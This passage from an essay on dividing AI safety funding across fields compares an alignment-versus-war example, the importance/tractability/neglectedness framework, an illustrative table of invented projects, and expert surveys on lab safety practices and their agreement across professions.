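Riché wasn't convinced. He thought uncertainty was a reason to spread money over several fields and improve the estimates, but not to discard them unless better information existed. He thought the three alignment scenarios overlapped little with war and misuse. He agreed that a more precise model would help and that comparing specific plans was better, but pointed out that comparing fields took far less effort. He asked whether the survey showed that technical alignment, governance, cooperation and preventing misuse were all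 within a factor of ten of one another in importance. Clarke did not answer that question in the thread.

Riché is right that a foundation can't wait for certainty and that rough estimates are better than pretending to have none. His claim about a factor of ten also fits the survey's averages, since the median total for the alignment scenarios was at most five times the median for war.

But similar averages can hide strong disagreement, as they did in the survey. An equal split could still be a sensible hedge for a foundation that cannot tell who is right, though it would be a poor description of what experts believe. Finding out who is right might be more useful than extra work in any one field.

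Clarke's point about fields and scenarios is the most damaging to Riché's method, though not necessarily to his conclusion. Suppose alignment failure has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and war has a 1% chance. If better cooperation cuts the chance of war by a fifth and the chance of alignment failure by a tenth, it removes 0.2 percentage points of risk from war and 0.5 from alignment failure. Most of the benefit of cooperation then comes from a scenario that a one-to-one match would assign to alignment research. Counting both effects makes cooperation look more important, and so closer in importance to alignment research, than counting its effect on war alone.

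A factor of ten is also too wide to set a budget, because it would allow anything from equal spending to $10 million for one field and $1 million for another. Clarke is right that the foundation eventually has to compare particular plans, but Riché's rougher comparison can still give it a reason not to put everything into one field.

### Why likelihood doesn't set a budget

Riché said he was comparing only importance. He took the term from a framework associated with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which also includes tractability (how much progress extra work would make) and neglectedness (how little others are already doing). The three should be considered together because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth.

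The table compares three invented projects that cost $10 million each. The assumed chance of a catastrophe is 5% from alignment failure, 1% from war, and 1% from misuse.

| Project | Effect | Catastrophe risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| More alignment research | Cuts alignment failure by 1% | 0.05 points |
| A military hotline for AI incidents | Cuts war by 8% | 0.08 points |
| Protecting AI models from theft | Cuts alignment failure by 0.6% and misuse by 6% | 0.09 points |

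Alignment failure is by far the most likely scenario, but the project that addresses only that scenario ranks last. Here, many people already work on alignment, so another team adds little. The hotline ranks higher because nobody has set one up. Protecting models ranks first because it reduces two risks.

A difference between professions could still change the ranking. If a policy researcher puts the chance of war at 1.5% instead of 1%, the hotline lowers that chance by 0.12 percentage points and ranks first. But if the hotline would cut the chance of war by only 2%, it ranks last on either estimate. Experts may know much less about what a hotline would achieve than about the chance of war, so the foundation might learn more from studying past hotlines than from another survey about scenarios.

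Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how tractable each risk was, but comparing their two scenarios gives a hint. Mitigations lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe more for competitive dynamics than for power centralisation, even though power centralisation started higher. The researchers caution that a large drop might mean that a risk is easier to reduce, that work on it has already begun, or only that its estimate started higher.

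They also argue that safeguards built into an AI model, such as filters on what users can ask, could reduce many risks at once, because the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. That makes such safeguards attractive when professions disagree about scenarios. But these safeguards wouldn't stop a few companies from gaining too much power, which is a problem for competition law. If nobody knows how to reduce a risk, it may be necessary to restrict the technology itself.

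### Do professions agree on measures?

People who fear different catastrophes may still want the same things done. In spring 2023, Jonas Schuett, another organiser of the 2020 survey, led a survey of 51 experts from AI labs, academia, civil society and elsewhere about 50 practices that leading labs might adopt (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). On average, 85.2% agreed that labs should adopt a given practice. Ninety-eight per cent supported assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit models.

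On a scale from −2 to 2, average support was 1.54 among lab staff, 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. The people facing the new rules liked them most, possibly because they knew the practices best, since their employers already followed some of them. Schuett and colleagues report that lab staff differed significantly from both other groups. However, their test compared individual ratings, and one enthusiastic person could supply up to 50 of them, so the difference is less certain than the test suggests.

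The survey found no significant differences on any single practice, but with only 25 people from labs and 13 from each of the other two groups, it could have missed large ones. Lab staff rated notifying a government before deploying a powerful model at 0.5, while academics rated it at 1.5. Lab staff rated letting labs scrutinise one another at 1.2, and academics rated it at 0.3. Either gap could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to treat the lack of significant differences as proof that the groups agree.

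The survey also grouped respondents by sector rather than profession, so it can't show whether alignment researchers and policy staff agreed. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised support, since it is easier to favour an audit than to agree on who conducts it and what happens if the model fails. Two outside evaluators rated the work highly in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, but worried about the choice of respondents and the gap between agreeing in the abstract and implementing the practices.

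The 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues comes closer to comparing professions. Its 76 respondents included 29 specialists in AI safety and 12 in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as experts on infrastructure, democracy and discrimination. They rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk. Three measures did well against all four:

- sharing reports of safety incidents (70–91% agreed that it would work, depending on the risk);
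- assessing risks before deployment (70–86%);
- independent audits before deployment (62–87%).

Uuk and colleagues describe particularly strong consensus across the expert groups on these three measures, but they don't give percentages for each group. Their chart of preferred measures shows only how many of each measure's supporters came from each field. The survey's four risks did not include AI systems escaping human control, so it can't show whether a measure that appeals to people worried about weapons would satisfy those worried about alignment failure.

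Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it, which removes some of the hardest questions, including cost. But they did have to choose the ten measures that would work best together, and almost two-thirds included independent audits. That is better evidence of a shared priority than approval of a long list.

The 2026 Delphi study found similar agreement about who should act. For nearly all 24 risks, the median expert held both the developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies highly or primarily responsible. A partly different group of specialists rated each risk, so experts on weapons and experts on misalignment seem to hold the same institutions responsible.

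Agreement becomes harder when measures compete for money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, but notes that its contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise the research objectives it lists. A foundation could use such lists to find projects that several professions support, then ask members of each profession separately how they would divide a fixed sum among those projects.
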